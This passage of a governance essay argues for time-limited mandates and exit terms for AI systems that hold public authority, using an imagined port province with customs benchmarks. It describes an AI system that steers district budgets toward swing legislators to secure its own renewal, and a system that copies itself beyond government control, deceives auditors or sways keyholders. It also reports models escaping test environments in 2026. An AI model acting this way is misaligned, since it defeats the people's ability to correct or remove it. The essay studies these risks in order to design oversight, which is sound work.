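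The system must also have no power over the length or scope of its own mandate, or over the elections and courts that could end that mandate. In Bosnia, the rule-of-law standard for ending the international authority changed while that authority was still in place. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a software agent's permitted behaviour by its mandate, independently of how the agent chooses actions. It also requires authority to stay within bounds at each delegation, so an agent could not give another agent more power than it had itself.

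A budget makes this separation difficult, because almost any spending can influence an election or a court. The legislature could set funding for judges and election officials by a fixed formula, but it would still have to watch how the system spent the rest.

### A missed benchmark in an imagined province

Suppose a province's main port receives 1,000 containers a day. The national parliament lets an AI system assess customs duty there and divide the provincial budget among districts, under a mandate that lapses after two years. The 60-member provincial assembly can renew the mandate but cannot change its exit terms. In month 18, the national audit office reports on three benchmarks.

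| Benchmark | Before the system | Target | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to clear a container | 6 days | 2 days | 1.5 days |
| Containers with undeclared goods, from random inspections | 20% | 8% | 6% |
| Containers staff can assess in a day without the system | 1,000 | 800 | 450 |

The system has done its job very well, but the province is losing the ability to remove it. Before the mandate began, 250 assessors each handled four containers a day. Only 150 are left, and each now handles three.

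If the law allowed withdrawal only after the province had met every benchmark, the system would stay, and nobody would have much reason to train assessors. If the law fixed an end date and ignored the benchmark, the staff would take over in month 24 and leave 550 containers a day unassessed, a backlog of 16,500 after 30 days. The port could instead release those 550 containers unchecked each day, but if their owners paid an average of $400 too little on each, the province would lose $220,000 a day.

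Under the terms suggested above, the missed benchmark would reduce the system's role from month 19. Staff would assess 400 containers a day themselves for practice, and a cut in the operator's fee would pay for 60 new assessors. By month 24, 210 assessors could each handle 3.5 containers a day, or 735 in total. This would still be below 800, so the assembly could not fully renew the mandate. It could vote for a single six-month extension, during which the system would only make recommendations and people would make every decision.

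In month 30, the 210 assessors are again handling four containers each per day, or 840 in total, so the assembly can choose between giving the system a new two-year mandate and returning to human administration. If the assessors had still been handling only 735 a day, the system's authority would have ended anyway, and the government would have lost about $106,000 a day in unpaid duty on the other 265 containers. This rule gives politicians who like the system a reason to keep enough people able to work without it.

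The system's control of the budget is a greater danger than its customs work. Suppose renewal needs 31 votes and 28 members favour it. If the system moves road money to the districts of three undecided members, it may win the vote. This could happen even if the system has no plan to stay in power, because a system that learns from which budgets parliament approves may learn to favour the districts of members whose votes matter. Parliament could prevent the most obvious form of this by fixing each district's share and letting the system decide only how to spend money within a district.

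Parliament could also repeal the exit terms under enough pressure from importers. Requiring two votes several months apart would make a hasty repeal harder, but the people who wrote the law could still change it.

### If the system governs better

The most serious objection to automatic exit is that it may harm the people it is supposed to protect. The imagined province would go back to slower clearance and perhaps more smuggling. If a system ran hospitals well, patients could die if less capable officials replaced it. On this view, ending a good administration because of a date is as unwise as closing the peacekeeping mission in Macedonia was.

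The legislature can keep a good system by renewing its mandate before it lapses. The permanent cost is that of keeping people able to take over from the system. Suppose this costs the province $10 million a year, and being unable to remove a system that had gone wrong would cost $500 million. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is more than 2% a year. Nobody knows the real chance, and a government confident that it was much lower than 2% could reasonably spend less.

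Wrongly ending an AI system's authority may also be easier to correct than wrongly keeping it. A province can restore the system's authority within weeks if the software and computers are still available, but it may be unable to remove a system it should not have kept. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could allow institutions to preserve particular goals for an extremely long time. The argument for erring towards exit is therefore stronger for AI systems than for peacekeeping, where leaving too early can restart a war. It is weaker for services in which even a short interruption kills people, which would need a longer wind-down.

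"Better" also depends on what people want from government. Faster customs clearance is easy to value, but residents may accept somewhat worse services from politicians they can vote out. Simon Chesterman thought the UN's administrators should be accountable for how they used their power, and an efficient AI system would not remove the need for accountability.

### Whether to grant the authority at all

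A government doesn't need exit terms for authority it never gives to an AI system. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues for a "Non-Delegable Core", a set of decisions that no government can legitimately delegate to algorithms, however capable they become. It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement in context. Each of these decisions needs a human who is present, accountable and traceable.

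In the imagined province, a system might still calculate the duty on a container, but a person would have to decide whether to seize the goods, and the assembly would choose between clinics and roads. The system would lose most of its power over the budget and most of its influence over its own renewal.

The boundary is hard to draw, since even a routine delay in paying a pension can have irreversible consequences. A human signature may also mean little if an official approves hundreds of recommendations a day. But the argument is convincing for decisions that an AI system makes alone and that nobody can undo in time, because audits, renewal votes and human-run periods work too slowly to offer much protection. A government would be wise to keep such decisions in human hands, even if performance suffers somewhat.

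### A system able and willing to defy its terms

No clause can bind a system that is able and willing to defy it. Such a system might copy itself to computers outside the government's control, deceive the auditors, or persuade two of the three keyholders not to act. A court could rule that the system's authority had ended, but the ruling would matter only if people could still run the customs service and stop the system's payments.

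Technical barriers are not fully reliable either. According to CyberScoop, during the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped internal testing environments, and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. A government should therefore test its barriers instead of assuming that they work, although these incidents do not show that the models would resist a lawful order to give up authority.

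Exit terms can still deal with more ordinary failures, such as an operator that wants to keep its contract, a legislature that avoids decisions, or a workforce that has forgotten how to do the job. They can also limit how much authority a system gains before anyone knows how it will behave. The province could start with one customs office, and the assembly could extend the system to the rest of the port only after that office's staff had cut it off and run the office themselves.
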